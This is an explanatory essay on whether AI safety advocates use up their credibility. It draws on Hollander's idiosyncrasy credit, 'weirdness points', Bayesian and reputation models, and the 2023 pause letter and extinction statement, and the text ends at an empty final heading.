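# Credibility as a Spendable Resource in AI Safety Advocacy

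## What is the claim that AI safety advocates can use up their credibility?

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press for action against severe harms from advanced artificial intelligence, including the possibility that humans lose control of it. They do not form one organisation or agree on what to ask for. Some want testing and reporting rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Others want a pause, which is a temporary or indefinite halt to developing more capable models. Many think AI could kill all humans, a possibility the field calls extinction risk.

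Few AI safety advocates can order anyone to do anything, so they have to persuade scientists, officials, companies and voters, many of whom cannot check the technical argument. Advocates therefore rely heavily on credibility, which is how far a given audience believes a source to be both competent and honest. They disagree about whether they can run out of it.

### The claim and the counterclaim

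In its strongest form, the claim is that an audience will give only so much trust to people who bring strange and frightening news. Each alarming forecast, unpopular demand or embarrassing ally uses up some of that trust, even if the forecast is sound and the demand wise, and the trust is slow to come back. An advocate who uses it up in a quiet year, on a proposal that had no chance of passing, will therefore lack it when a government is about to make an important decision and wants to know whom to believe. Effective altruists (members of a philosophical and philanthropic movement about doing the most good, whose donors have funded much AI safety work) informally call this allowance "weirdness points", and social psychologists have a related term, "idiosyncrasy credit".

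The 2026 forum essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* explicitly compares credibility to a bank account. It criticizes advocates who post about housing policy or the Middle East in between warnings about AI. It treats such opinions as a tax on the mission, taken from an account of credibility with outsiders that the whole movement shares. The sharing is the more important part of the comparison, because it means one reckless advocate can harm the others. A protester in San Francisco can use up credibility that a policy analyst in Washington has built, without asking, so the analyst has a reason to want the protester to stop.

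The AI policy writer Anton Leicht made roughly this case in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, when campaigns to build popular support were growing. In his view, AI safety had authentic public support and a high reputation among experts, and a popular movement would put both at risk. Opponents would blame everyone who works under the AI safety label for the protesters' worst moments, since few outsiders know the field well enough to tell its groups apart. If officials discovered that donors had organised a wave of phone calls, they would start to discount even the calls that would have come anyway, because all of them would look like astroturfing, a funded campaign posing as spontaneous feeling. This was a forecast based more on political reasoning than on measurements, but the mechanism is specific enough to check.

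The counterclaim starts from honesty, the other half of the definition. Caution may protect an advocate's reputation for competence, but it doesn't improve their reputation for honesty and can damage it. Someone who privately expects a catastrophe but publicly asks for a reporting form looks sensible only until people learn what they privately expect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which in 2024 rejected advice to save up its credibility, wrote that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with it in private but gave a watered-down version in public. If that is right, those organisations could lose credibility if the difference became known.

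Listeners also judge a warning by whether the person giving it acts as though it were true. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (vitalik.eth, 2026) writes that when people sincerely believe AI may soon destroy the world and keep building it at full speed, it is natural to ask whether they are some kind of death cult. The essay about the shared account relies on the same reaction, although it argues for restraint. In its example, an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth goes on television to discuss it and then tweets about zoning reform, which makes viewers wonder how real the asteroid can be. Making a very modest request could raise the same doubt.

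On this view, silence and understatement reduce trust, just as alarm can. Speaking plainly builds trust, especially when the speaker said something unwelcome early and events later proved it right. Saved credibility also loses its value if the chance to use it passes. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) raises this worry, arguing that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 had opened a brief window of attention while policymakers were still worrying about the wrong risks.

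The two sides disagree mainly about what an audience punishes, and less about whether trust matters. Rationing strange-sounding messages makes sense if audiences punish strangeness, but it makes things worse if they punish people whose words and actions don't match their beliefs. One act can easily provoke both reactions, making a speaker seem less competent but more honest.

### Who the advocates are

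Some advocates are researchers who draw on a reputation they earned elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who used to work at Google, is the most famous. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress towards superintelligence. The same person can be both a researcher and a campaigner. David Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of a group called Evitable. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argued that voters want a pause on AI itself.

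Policy organisations draft proposals and brief the people who might adopt them. ControlAI has briefed more than 140 British lawmakers. The Center for AI Safety publishes a widely circulated newsletter, and Encode combines youth advocacy with work on narrow issues such as sexual images of children. MIRI began as a research institute but now puts most of its effort into informing policymakers and the public. MIRI (2024) said it made this change because it considers an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without an international effort to suspend frontier research.

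PauseAI and Stop AI are the main protest groups. PauseAI forbids its members from doing anything illegal, and its demonstrations have often been very small. Michael Trazzi, an activist who found the protests too brief, told the AI policy publication Transformer that he spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices (*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, 2025).

Much of the money comes from a few places. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds causes central to effective altruism, including AI. The Future of Life Institute pays online creators to make material about AI safety, and had funded 30 projects by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AI companies now donate too. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose network backs pro-regulation candidates in both parties (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*).

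Some employees of AI companies took the job because the technology worries them. They can argue for caution from inside or resign publicly. The essayist Scott Alexander calls the second course SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and opposes it. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (publishing as thezvi), summarises his reasoning. Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably will not happen, and that without one, survival depends on companies where people who understand the danger still have a say. In his view, urging those people to quit weakens this fallback. Mowshowitz answers that resignations obviously raise awareness and that reasonable versions of the strategy probably help even the fallback. This is the newest form of the dispute over spending influence, and by November 2026 it was prominent enough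 that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) gave it half of *AISN #85*, an edition of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

### Access and public pressure

Access is the ability to reach and advise decision-makers, who can withdraw it. *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), reports that about 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. The co-founder has used two methods of advising officials. The first, which the essay calls the bazooka, is to deliver a prepared message regardless of what the official needs. The second is to be a useful assistant. The adviser finds out what the official is working on that month, sends a short note on it even if it has little to do with catastrophic risk, and waits. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the adviser's real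 concern, and by then the two trust each other.

Being blunt in a meeting is riskier for a campaigner when there are few other people to meet. A parliament has hundreds of members, so a campaigner who alienates one can try the next. In an executive branch, perhaps three or four people matter for AI policy, and they all know each other. Even so, the CeSIA writer thinks tact can go too far, because an adviser who never explains the real danger risks becoming a sycophant.

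Public pressure works from outside, through the press, protests, open letters, advertising and elections, and aims to make inaction politically damaging for officials. It leaves people free to say what they believe. It also requires a different sort of trust, because voters have to take the warning seriously and officials have to believe that the voters' concern is real. This is why Leicht worries so much about astroturfing.

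The methods support each other more than their labels suggest. CeSIA commissioned a poll that found nine-to-one French support for "red lines" on AI, and uses it in private to assure advisers that a measure carries no political risk. Access also has risks. An election can end it, and it can offend people who were not part of the discussions. In a comment on *Shift resources to advocacy now*, one reader contends that advocates took technocratic proposals to the Biden administration because it held power, and that its adoption of some of them was enough to create lasting Republican opposition. If the commenter is right, advocates lost trust through quiet, polite work rather than by raising alarm.

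### Four audiences

Fellow scientists can help an AI safety advocate by signing a statement, refereeing a paper, offering a job, or telling an official that the advocate knows the subject. When they decline, the advocate also loses credibility with policymakers, who ask scientists about technical claims they cannot verify themselves. Scientists may doubt an advocate's competence without doubting their honesty. For example, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, a sceptical essay from autumn 2026, criticises public debate for treating extinction warnings as either true or a ploy, and proposes that they are sincere but mistaken, and bad for AI safety.

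Advocates want meetings, wording in official texts, and votes from officials and legislators. These have become harder to get on expertise alone. Leicht observes in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that decision-makers now have their own views and much less demand for neutral information from clever outsiders, so advice needs allies and political capital behind it.

AI companies control jobs, computing power for safety research, and the models. *Let's have more partial insiders* lists a model's weights, internal activations, training data, and training environments as things an outside researcher might hope to receive. A company can stop providing any of these, so a researcher who depends on them could lose them by campaigning against the company.

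The public can support a cause with votes, donations and phone calls to representatives, and people usually withhold that support because they care more about something else. In September 2026, the pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a week in which attention to it had grown as much as in the whole previous year. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes these figures in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

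An act that raises someone's standing with one of these audiences may lower it with another. That same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown of AI development. His competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed with him, but President Trump rejected the idea, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* (2026). On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspected that the companies' real reason for wanting a slowdown was their heavy spending.

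### Chronology

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months on training models stronger than GPT-4, and in May a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety placed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November OpenAI's board fired Altman and reinstated him within days. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In August investors and OpenAI's president launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published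 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Alex Bores, sponsor of New York's AI safety bill and Leading the Future's top target, narrowly lost a congressional primary in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, and the calls for a slowdown followed. Democrats won Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and the super PACs on the industry's side achieved little with their spending, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

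### Criticism, lost trust and lost influence

The abuse that AI safety advocates receive is weak evidence that they have used up their credibility, though people who think they have often cite it. Super PACs with industry money call advocates "doomers". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) quotes a slogan that the US Defense Department posted after Coxon's resignation, "Americanism, not effective altruism". Criticism is easy to make, and much of it comes from people who already opposed what the advocates want, so their insults don't show that anybody has changed their mind.

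To show that an act reduced trust in advocates, researchers have to ask the same audience about the advocates before and after it, or compare the answers of people who saw it with those of people who did not. Most polling is about AI rather than the advocates. Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but a voter could agree with that and still think the people who first said it are cranks.

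Loss of influence is a separate matter, and it shows in decisions, such as when an official cancels a meeting or legislators drop a clause from a bill. Even insiders find it hard to measure. The CeSIA writer counts how often official documents cite the group's recommendations, but reports an objection from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI that officials mostly cite language they already found acceptable. The causes of lost influence are even harder to identify. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which advocates had counted as a success, but he could do so because he had won an election, and the advocates' credibility with the officials who wrote the order may not have changed. Advocates can also have influence without credibility, since a legislator who thinks they are fanatics may still vote for their bill if enough constituents call about it.

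## How could credibility be gained and lost?

Suppose an advocate tells a parliamentary committee that within a year somebody will use an AI model to black out a city. People who worry about spending credibility would agree that this testimony puts some of it at risk, but they have at least four different ideas of how, which differ on when the advocate loses trust and with whom. If audiences punish departures from what respectable people say, the advocate loses trust immediately, whether or not the blackout later happens. If they punish error, most of the effect comes at the end of the year and depends on whether the blackout has happened. If they punish people for taking sides, the advocate loses trust with one party and may gain it with the other. And if the advocate has used up the committee's willingness to do favours, its members may believe every word and still turn down the next request.

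All four can be true of the same audience, but they need separating because advice that suits one can be bad under another. For example, someone who fears looking odd will save alarming claims for the right moment. Waiting doesn't help a person whose real problem is a poor track record, and it makes that record worse if the danger arrives before they have warned of it.

### Departing from norms

The oldest version of the idea comes from social psychology. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, wanted to explain why psychologists described leaders both as upholders of their group's norms and as the people with the most freedom to change them. He proposed that leaders conform early, and that this earns them the freedom to innovate later. A newcomer who behaves as the group expects, and who is visibly good at whatever the group exists to do, builds up favourable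 impressions among the other members. Hollander called these accumulated impressions idiosyncrasy credit, and defined it by how far a person can depart from the group's common expectations before the others impose sanctions.

A person gains credit with a group by being competent at its main activity, being likeable, and having standing in the wider world. Recent odd behaviour reduces that credit, by an amount that depends on how serious and how frequent it is. When the credit runs out, the group stops regarding the person as a member. In Hollander's dated examples, an American who publicly espoused communism would very likely exhaust his credit with society quickly, and a fraternity man who grew a beard might suffer a similar loss among his friends.

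The theory differs from a bank account in several ways. A person has separate standing in each group, and can have a lot in one and almost none in another. The same strange remark also lowers a high-status member's standing less than a marginal member's. And groups form particular expectations of their leaders, so a leader whom followers expect to innovate can lose standing by taking a passive course that seems safe. A scientist whom officials consult because of his known worries about AI could easily lose standing in the same way by staying silent, since they expect him to voice those worries.

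Hollander's 1958 paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. He conceded that a single balance of credits, which the individual knows about and can draw on, only approximates reality. The idea fits advocacy even less closely, since in his theory credits belong to members of a group. An AI researcher is a member when speaking to other AI researchers, but is a visitor in a senator's office, with only an outside reputation and no early period of conformity to draw on.

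The norms account differs in its timing. If it is right, trust should fall when the advocate makes the strange claim, before anyone can know whether it is true, and should fall less for an advocate with high standing.

### Weirdness points

Effective altruists reached a similar idea independently. Peter Hurford, who now publishes as Peter Wildeford, had often heard of "weirdness points" but could not find a definitive statement of the idea, so he wrote *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely* (2014). He argues from the halo effect, the tendency to let one impression of a person affect all the others. If one thing about someone seems weird, the rest will too. A person who presses friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, have their bodies frozen after death and support open borders will meet resistance on everything, while someone who picks one of these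 might get friends to consider it.

Hurford therefore advised dressing conventionally and preferring an ordinary policy that does almost as much good, such as a better tax credit for low earners in place of a universal basic income. He even wondered whether effective altruism should split up its causes, so that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, would say little about AI risk and leave the subject to MIRI. He also recommended the "door-in-face" technique, in which the persuader opens with a very large request and then retreats to a smaller one. This fits poorly with his other advice, because opening with a large request would waste points if such requests simply used them up.

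He opens the post with a disclaimer that the support for it is not all that strong and that he is sceptical himself, and he ends by asking for a literature review and some market research. In 2022 he added that people had taken the post more seriously than he wanted. He thought effective altruism had enough standing by then that it could be weird, and he was unsure whether the post had done more good than harm.

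The word "set" in the title drew some of the best replies. One commenter objected that nobody has a set amount. People can be as weird as they choose, and the only lesson is that the weirder they are, the less attention others pay them. This changes the advice a good deal, because an advocate with a fixed amount who talks about extinction has to keep quiet about something else. If the commenter is right, the advocate has to ask whether each statement is worth the attention it loses, and may have no reason to cut back elsewhere.

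Others pointed out that people can also gain points. Some listeners who find that someone's strange claim was true want to hear what else that person believes. Another commenter warned against retracting an odd position, because people who say silly things and then retract them lose the credibility to hold any odd view. Hurford most readily accepted the objection that "weird" combines several judgements, including that a person is unserious, untrustworthy or unrealistic. These are different problems for AI safety advocates. Dressing better might help an advocate who seems unserious, though not one whom a legislator considers honest and clever but useless as an ally because the proposal can't pass.

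In *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well*, the essayist Gwern applies the idea of a credibility budget to prose. Gwern argues that the stranger the content, the plainer the form should be, and that writers can gain extra tolerance through polish and a prestigious affiliation. The essay compares Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both warned early about superintelligence. Bostrom wrote as an Oxford philosopher, while Yudkowsky often wrote in parables and fiction. Many of their ideas were the same, but only Yudkowsky was mocked on stage and in novels. The comparison is suggestive, but the two differ in much besides format, and Gwern acknowledges that some of the pattern may come from people disliking less popular theories.

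### Which kinds of weirdness need a budget?

The most careful examination of the weirdness budget is *The economy of weirdness* (2015), an essay by the researcher Katja Grace. Grace agreed that weirdness often has a downside, then asked what would have to be true for people to need to budget it. She considered seven models of how weirdness works, and only one of them really implies a budget.

In that model, a trait becomes acceptable when admired people have it, so an admired person can make an odd cause more acceptable by taking it up. But each odd cause makes the person a little less admired, which weakens their next endorsement, so they have reason to be selective. There are two simpler models, one where weirdness is just a bad quality, like laziness, and one where it is bad only because it is rare. In both, every weird trait counts against a person, but having one does not make it harder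 to take on another.

Grace thought policy opinions are mostly divisive, pleasing some people and repelling others. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what one needs. A writer who wants a few people to buy a book or fund a research group can accept a trait that 90% of the public dislikes and 10% loves, but someone who needs everybody to find them basically acceptable can't. Opinions also come in clusters, so voicing one makes voicing the next less risky, not more. Once a person has called for abolishing the minimum wage, most of those who hate free-market ideas have already left, so the next free-market proposal will please the people who remain and repel almost nobody.

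Grace added a warning for people who want to spread ideas, since listeners who come to dislike a person will often dislike the person's causes too. She also noticed that a charity's interests can conflict with its members' interests. A whale charity wants its members to talk only about whales, even if a member who cares about several things would do better by talking about all of them. The same conflict arises when people complain about AI safety advocates who post about housing policy.

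Groups also differ in what they find strange, and people can sometimes change groups. Eccentrics may therefore lose the acquaintances who mind, and after that lose no more credibility by being eccentric. If so, they should express all their unusual views early. Campaigners who are recruiting members can do this, but lobbyists can't, because they can't choose a different Senate to persuade.

In another model, weirdness matters because of what people infer from it. An interviewer who sees a torn shirt infers that the candidate doesn't know the customs or owns no better shirt, and the candidate can undo most of the damage by explaining that a bush tore it on the way in. The damage therefore depends on what else the listener knows. By the same reasoning, a call for a pause might do very little harm to an engineer's credibility if the listener mainly suspects people who want pauses of not understanding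 the technology.

Finally, weirdness can be honest, and hiding it can also damage credibility. Someone who campaigns for foreign aid and then switches to space travel looks flaky, unless they have said all along that they want to do whatever does the most good for the money. An advocate who moves from reporting rules to a pause has the same problem, unless they explained at the start why reporting came first. Grace ended her essay unsure how weird people should be and suspected that it depends on the person and the aim. The essay contains no data, but it shows that weirdness could be harmful without drawing on a limited budget, and that most explanations of the harm give no reason to think such a budget exists.

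### Being wrong

An audience might judge advocates only by how often their warnings prove correct, regardless of how strange the warnings sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in response to evidence, shows how the advocates' credibility would then change. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

An observer thinks a source is either careful or alarmist. A careful source warns in 90% of the cases that turn out to be dangerous and 10% of the safe ones, while an alarmist warns in 80% of both. The observer starts out 70% sure that the source is careful. The source then warns of a danger that doesn't arrive. A careful source had a 10% chance of making that mistake, and an alarmist had an 80% chance. Multiplying each chance by the observer's initial confidence in that kind of source gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for careful and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for alarmist.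 The observer should now be 0.07 / 0.31, or about 23%, sure that the source is careful. The same method works for the other combinations of warning and outcome.

| What the source did | What happened | Confidence that the source is careful (was 70%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warned | No danger | 23% |
| Warned | Danger | 72% |
| Stayed silent | No danger | 91% |
| Stayed silent | Danger | 54% |

The false alarm does great damage, and correct warnings hardly repair it. The source would need 18 confirmed warnings in a row to bring the observer's trust back to 70%, whereas two correct silences would raise it above that. This is because alarmists also usually warn of real dangers, but they rarely stay quiet when nothing is wrong. Restraint therefore builds trust here too, but only when the silence is correct. Silence before a real danger lowers the observer's trust from 70% to 54%.

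The second row of the table shows a small rise in trust, whereas it would show a fall if speaking used up trust. In this account, a source loses trust by being wrong, not by speaking. More generally, before knowing what the source will do or what will happen, the observer can average the possible later confidence levels, weighting each by how likely it seems. That average is exactly 70%, the same as the starting confidence, and the two are equal in any example that follows Bayes' rule. An audience of this kind therefore can't expect its trust to fall merely because the source keeps talking.

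The table shows confidence after the outcome is known, but a warning can lower confidence before then, which matters a lot for AI. If the observer thinks that only one case in ten is dangerous, hearing a warning is already some evidence of alarmism, and confidence drops to about 34%. Confirmation would raise it to 72%. Morris (1997) made a related point about scientists. Incompetent scientists get startling results more often, so a competent one who reports something really surprising may find that colleagues take later work less seriously, and does better to establish a reputation with conservative findings first. This is very close to the sequence Hollander described, but it requires no norms, only listeners who make reasonable guesses. If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would be left to regain confidence in the person who gave it, so people who give such warnings have to rely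 on smaller predictions that events can settle sooner.

Many forecasters give a danger a probability instead of predicting outright that it will happen, and that probability affects how much credibility they can gain or lose. Suppose an observer is 70% confident in a source's view of the world and 30% confident in a rival view that gives some event a 1% chance. If the event doesn't happen, the observer's confidence in the source falls to about 68% if the source had given it a 10% chance, but to about 19% if the source had given it 90%. If the event does happen, confidence in a source that gave it 10% rises to about 96%, so a 10% forecast risks a loss of two points for a possible gain of 26.

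How much credibility a forecaster loses depends on how far their number was from the rival's, not on how terrible the predicted event is. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of human extinction within a year loses almost no credibility when the year passes uneventfully. Small losses add up, though, and a source who gives a fresh 10% every year for ten uneventful years ends with credibility of about 47%. This assumes that listeners remember the number, but some will remember only that somebody said we might all die. Real forecasts with missed dates have tested how listeners respond.

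Some laboratory evidence suggests that people judge advisers in roughly this way. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) put participants in groups of five investors and one adviser for 20 rounds. Each investor could keep a sum of money or put it into a project that paid more when its quality was high and when others invested too. Only the adviser received a hint about the quality, and the adviser sometimes profited from full investment when the investors could not. Bad advice reduced an adviser's later influence. Advice to invest also worked better when the adviser gave it less often. This fits the case for rationing, but it fits the accuracy account equally well, since investors had good reason to trust advisers who held back when investing would hurt them. Of the changes the experimenters tried, giving the adviser better information helped most.

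In one result that fits neither account neatly, an adviser lost influence when a recommendation failed to pay, even if it failed only because too few investors had followed it. A call for AI companies to slow down together also works only if enough of them follow it. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors and might well blame the people who had asked, although the request would have been good if every company had agreed.

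### Taking sides

In the table, a confirmed warning raises trust slightly, but only because the alarmist sometimes fails to warn. If the alarmist warned every time, the same confirmed warning would lower trust from 70% to about 68%. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) builds a theory around this kind of effect.

In Morris's model, an adviser has good but imperfect information. She either shares the decision-maker's aims or is biased and wants the same answer whatever the facts. Biased advisers give that answer more often than honest ones do, so giving it lowers an adviser's reputation even when it turns out to be correct. For example, a decision-maker might start out 70% sure that an adviser is honest. If the adviser's information is correct three times in four, and a biased adviser always gives her favoured answer, then hearing that answer lowers the decision-maker's confidence to 64%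 if it turns out correct and to 37% if it turns out wrong. Advising the other way raises her reputation even if that advice was mistaken. One of Morris's examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba and did not want people to think her soft on communism.

In AI policy, an official who suspects that AI safety advocates mostly want the government to control an industry will count a licensing proposal as further evidence of that. An official without that suspicion will judge the same proposal on its merits, and one who suspects the industry of buying experts may think better of the person who made it. Trust can therefore rise in one audience and fall in another without shrinking in total. If half of a legislature goes from 60% trust to 75% and the other half falls from 60% to 45%, the average stays the same, but the advocate may have gained or lost the vote that decides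 a bill. Evidence for this account would be a single act that raises trust among some people and lowers it among others, with the losses persisting among the suspicious even after the advice proves sound.

The theory also implies that too much caution can make advice useless. An honest adviser who cares enough about her future influence begins to give the safe answer even when she believes the other one. Listeners understand this, so in the end her advice conveys no information. Judging advisers can silence honest ones in this way, but it also makes biased ones behave better and helps to expose them. Any of these effects may be the largest, so Morris does not conclude that listeners should stop judging advisers. An official who came to believe MIRI's charge that many AI safety organisations water down their views would have little reason to find their moderate proposals reassuring.

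This breakdown is certain only when future decisions matter to the adviser much more than the present one. If the present decision is important enough, she can tell the truth and accept the loss of credibility. Much of the disagreement over spending credibility may therefore be about when the important decisions will be made. Someone who thinks governments will make the decisive choices about AI this year should speak now, while someone who expects those choices to be spread over decades has a reason to hold back.

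If honest advisers can prove what they know, concern for reputation works in favour of the truth, so evidence that an official can check protects an advocate better than expert judgement does. The kind of bias that listeners suspect also matters. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies people who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In his model, as Morris explains, the dishonest adviser wants the opposite of whatever would serve the listener, rather than always favouring one answer, so an honest adviser loses nothing by telling the truth. Sobel also described when somebody benefits from "cashing in" on a reputation. In such models, the person who cashes in is an enemy who has told the truth for a while in order to mislead later. Although the phrase sounds like what advocates mean by spending credibility, it doesn't describe an honest adviser who tells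 officials something they don't want to hear.

### Using up favours

A legislator can believe an advocate completely and still be unable to help. One member can push only so many bills in a session, has limited staff time, and can ask party leaders for floor time or a difficult vote only so often before they stop tolerating it. Helping with a transparency bill in March may well rule out helping with export controls in May, even if the legislator thinks both are wise. Belief isn't limited in this way, because accepting one sound briefing doesn't make it harder to accept the next.

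An official's effort and political capital are limited, like a budget, and they can run out while the advocate's credibility stays intact. An advocate who mistakes the resulting refusal for a loss of credibility may soften a message that the official never minded.

Advocates can also replenish favours by being useful to officials, which has little to do with being right about AI. Sobel notes that people become credible by providing useful services as well as accurate information, and the CeSIA co-founder provides such a service by writing short notes on whatever an official is working on. But favours don't last as long as a reputation, because they lapse when the official leaves office or moves to another committee.

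This account is based on how legislatures work, not on experiments. Its distinctive implication is that an advocate's next request should be harder even after a success. If a bill passes, works well and makes its sponsor look good, the advocate has been neither odd nor wrong, but the sponsor may still want somebody else to carry the next one. A small request would help to distinguish this from a loss of trust. An official who still takes a briefing but won't sponsor a bill has probably run out of capacity, while one who refuses both may have stopped trusting the advocate. Raising alarm in public doesn't require a favour, so it shouldn't use any up unless it embarrasses an official who has already helped.

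### Paying for other people's mistakes

People often have to answer for their group's conduct as well as their own. Tirole (1993) explained why in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. Outsiders see individual records only imperfectly, so they use the group's past behaviour to guess what a member will do. The group's reputation would play no part if outsiders could see every record perfectly, and members would have no reason to protect it if outsiders could see none.

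One AI safety group's false alarm can reduce trust in another. Suppose observers think each of two groups is 70% likely to be a careful source rather than an alarmist, and one then raises a false alarm, which lowers its probability to 23%. An observer who can't tell the groups apart lowers both to 23%. An observer who thinks there is an even chance that they are the same kind of source, and otherwise judges them separately, lowers the other group to about 46%, so that group loses a third of its trust without having said anything. Credit spreads the same way. For this second observer, a correct silence by one group would raise the other to about 81%.

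Tirole argues that car workers have a reason to build good cars even though buyers never meet them, because their company can protect its name by dismissing people who damage it. AI safety advocates have no common employer. PauseAI can make rules for its own members but not for Stop AI's, and neither can discipline a researcher who makes a rash prediction in an interview. In Tirole's corruption example, newcomers inherit the suspicion that their elders earned. A single burst of bad conduct can leave a group distrusted for good, and a single clean-up has no lasting effect, though he presents this imbalance as suggestive and not as a general law. People with a tarnished record also have less reason to behave well afterwards. Similarly, an advocate whom officials already regard as an alarmist has little to lose by raising another alarm.

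Observers sometimes contrast advocates with one another instead of lumping them together. One commenter on Hurford's post argued that radicals make moderates look less weird, as vegans do for vegetarians. This works only if observers can tell the two apart, so the shared-reputation problem should be worst with audiences who know least about the field, and mildest for organisations with a long public record of their own.

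## Did signing the 2023 warnings cost scientists their standing?

People who sign an open letter deliberately lend it their reputation. A reader who has never heard of the organisation behind the letter may take it seriously because Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, has signed it, and may think less of Bengio if the letter later looks foolish. AI scientists had two prominent chances to take this risk in 2023, about two months apart, and the risk was different for each document.

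### The letter and the statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Signers therefore endorsed many policies, as well as some strong descriptions of the present, such as an "out-of-control race" between labs.

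The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else learned of it only when the institute invited them to sign. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the more than 1,100 people who had signed by 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune. The count eventually reached 31,810.

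The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no date or probability and proposes no policy. The center explained in a short preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a brief statement might show them how many others shared that concern. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did Bengio, Russell and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

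One of those executives, Sam Altman, had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) pointed out that the 22-word statement had hardly any more. Hinton had stayed off the March letter for a different reason. When he left Google that May, he told The New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise the company or its rivals in public until he had quit. Scientists employed by a company could lose their jobs for signing, whether or not it affected anyone's trust in them.

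| | March letter | May statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main demand | A pause of at least six months, imposed by governments if necessary | Treat extinction risk as a priority |
| Deadline | Immediate | None |
| Prominent signers | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, Russell | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the heads of three leading labs |
| Checks on signatures | Weak at first | Email confirmation or personal contact |
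| Easiest way to embarrass a signer | Ask why no lab paused, or quote a sentence the signer privately doubts | Ask why people who are building the technology signed too |

Six months after the letter calling for a pause, no leading lab had announced one. This didn't prove the signers wrong, because they had demanded a pause, not predicted one, but it let critics call the letter futile. The May statement was too vague for six months of events to embarrass its signers in the same way, or for them to be proved right soon. Musk also risked his reputation for honesty, because he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that he asked other companies to stop.

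### False names on the March letter

The institute had planned to release the letter under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media while anyone could still add a name. Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list, so for a few hours Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop work. *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, in Pirate Wires, reports that Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, confirmed that both signatures were fake. Pranksters had also added the rapper Ja Rule. The list also included President Xi Jinping of China and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly said he disagreed with the letter, according to *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'* in The Asia Business Daily.

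The institute acknowledged the false names in its FAQ, said it had improved its checks, and vouched for the names at the top of the list. It also conceded that some real signers had qualified their support, but said they did not all need to agree with every word. The false names were a clerical error and had no bearing on whether a pause was wise, but the letter's main evidence was who had signed it, so readers who found one invented name had reason to wonder about the others. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed each signer by email or personal contact.

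### Objections and replies

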